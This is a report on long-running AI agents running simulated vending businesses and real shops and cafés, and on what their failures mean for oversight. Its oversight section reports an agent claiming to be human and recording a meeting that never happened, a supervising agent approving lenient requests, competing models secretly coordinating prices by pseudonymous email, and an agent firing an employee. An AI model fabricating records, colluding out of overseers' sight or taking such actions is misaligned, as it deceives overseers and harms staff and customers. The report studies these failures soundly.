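In most of these tests, the model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and search them. Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the history reached that limit. Sales stopped on average 51 days after the limit was reached for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 86 days before it was reached for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

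This is good evidence that the failures didn't happen simply because the model's input was getting longer. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because an agent loses old information only after its memory is full, and for seven of the nine models sales stopped after that point. But forgetting is less likely to be the main cause, because in another test GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000 or 10,000.

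The records of individual runs suggest that agents had more trouble using information than storing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them. In the failed runs, the agent usually had the facts it needed to recover. One agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash sent hundreds of useless replies before it reread an old email and worked out from the date that its goods had arrived. It then started selling again.

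### Newer models in simulated businesses

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor, also by Andon Labs. Each model runs the business for a simulated year five times, and its score is the average amount of money it has at the end. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000.

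Vending-Bench 2 is also very long for an AI benchmark. A slide from a conference talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026) lists it at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks shown at 175 or fewer. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run but can see only 69,000 at a time. It therefore writes about a thousand times as much as its context can hold.

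*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a version of the simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, about 18% of Andon Labs' estimate for a person. The comparison is rough because competition may have lowered the agents' profits.

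Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found that the newer model did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7. The post also calls it more aligned than other recent Claude models, so it may have earned less partly because it behaved better, for example by being more honest with suppliers. A low bank balance doesn't show whether an agent lost track of the business or passed up a dishonest profit.

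*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test to a larger business. In this benchmark, one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines are in factories, offices, colleges and other places where people want different products, and the simulated demand comes from real sales records. All the machines share a warehouse. Orders take three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The agent can keep a notebook that survives compaction.

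Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple program that sets stock levels by standard formulas, using sales from the previous 30 days. Each model had three runs and started with 40,000 yuan.

| Manager | Average final assets, in yuan | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 3,950 |
| Simple program | 210,970 | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 2,118 |
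| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 517 |

All 15 runs made money, a clear improvement on the breakdowns of 2025, although the two simulations are different. Most of the agents kept the business going but ran it less well than a simple program using a few formulas. GPT-6.1 Sol was an exception, beating that program in all three of its runs, by 47% on average.

The agents had trouble learning from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly toward the end than near the beginning, though changing conditions could explain part of the slowdown. On day 163, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put four units of a product in each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units in total. It corrected the mistake, then made it again five days later. An agent using Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't been selling, although it already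 had 2,158 in the warehouse.

The information was available in both cases, so a larger memory wouldn't necessarily have helped. A rule that checked every order against the warehouse stock might have.

### Real shops

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent needed note-taking tools because the full history of the shop wouldn't fit in its context window. People carried the goods and stocked the shelves.

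The shop lost money. The agent turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Anthropic says learning and memory are substantial challenges but thinks better tools and instructions could have prevented many of the mistakes.

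A second trial largely supported this view. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and set reminders. Weeks with a loss became rare.

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. The agent didn't have to remember earlier losses because it had to check every time.

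Since Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. The agents still needed a lot of human help to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers.

In 2026 trials, Andon Labs had AI agents manage employees as well as stock. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco store where an agent, Luna, had $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the products and hired the staff but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. The founders helped with the lease and some permits.

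Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An early Bloomberg report, relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, put the loss at about $13,000. The agent calculated that the store had to take in around $500 a day to break even, and rent accounts for about half of that. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed SFGate's description of the store as having no customers and losing money fast.

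A Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona shows why the length of a trial matters. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a very favourable account of the first two weeks. In November, about six months later, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Novelty may well have brought in the first customers, and a two-week trial could not have shown whether they would come back, however fast the agent worked.

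These losses don't prove that the agents were incoherent. A new shop with high rent could lose money under a human manager too, and Andon Labs didn't run a comparable shop with one. The founders never expected the San Francisco store to make much money. The trials are better evidence of specific weaknesses, such as the forgotten shift, than of how far agents fall short of people at running a business.

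### Work that involves other people

METR's tests leave out most of what makes these jobs hard. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person.

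An engineer who spent a month building the invoicing program would probably show it to the company every week. In the second week, the company might decide that it doesn't need the oldest records, and in the third, that it wants a different screen for refunds. An agent in a METR-style test would get all its instructions at the start. It would have to work without help, but it would never have to change its plan because somebody had changed their mind. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence that the agent could handle weekly feedback.

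How often people intervene is a better indication of how independently agents work on real projects. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If a month-long project consisted of 28 six-hour tasks of this kind, people would have to intervene in at least 14 of them, or about two every three working days.

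An intervention could be a one-line answer or an afternoon of repairs, so counting interventions doesn't show how much human work remains. Kwa warns that halving the number of interventions may not halve the work, because a better agent will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. He also points out that some tasks are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. On METR's curve with k equal to 1, an agent with a one-month horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of up to about 3.4 hours. The true figure could be quite different, since METR's data can't support precise estimates at such high success rates.

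### What this means for oversight

The commenter who expected people to stay closely involved for longer if progress came through divided work also thought this would probably mean less concern about alignment early on. One likely reason is that each handover leaves notes and code that a person can inspect before the work continues. Another is that an agent that runs for only a few hours has little time to carry out a long plan of its own.

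But handovers make a project safer only if someone checks them. In Salesforce's ten-day experiment, the driver went through 211 sessions, while agents referred 25 matters to a person. As agents get faster and cheaper, people will probably read a smaller share of what the agents hand over.

The notes can also be false. During the first shop trial, Anthropic's agent claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email the company's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Another agent taking over at that point would have inherited the false record.

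Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode or how the agent recovered, but sees it as a sign of how unpredictable models can be in long contexts. Short runs might prevent some of this confusion, but someone would still have to track the shop's debts and promises from one run to the next.

Having one agent supervise another is not a reliable safeguard either. In the second trial, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager agent based on the same model. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, and warns that similar models could go wrong for the same reasons in many places at once. Dividing a project among a thousand runs of one model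 wouldn't protect against these shared failures.

Agents working side by side can also cooperate in ways nobody asked for. In the competition that Vending Times describes, the three models could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. A supervisor who looked at only one agent's sales could have missed the agreement.

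Andon Labs keeps people responsible for the most serious consequences of its own trials. It formally employs the store's staff, guarantees their pay, and can step in. This arrangement mattered in August, when the agent decided to dismiss one of the employees (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*).

Limiting how long an agent may run would be a simple precaution for other companies, but it wouldn't limit the size of the projects agents could complete. A team of agents could do months of human work through runs of an hour or two each. Oversight would have to cover the whole project, including the notes, shared files and messages between agents.
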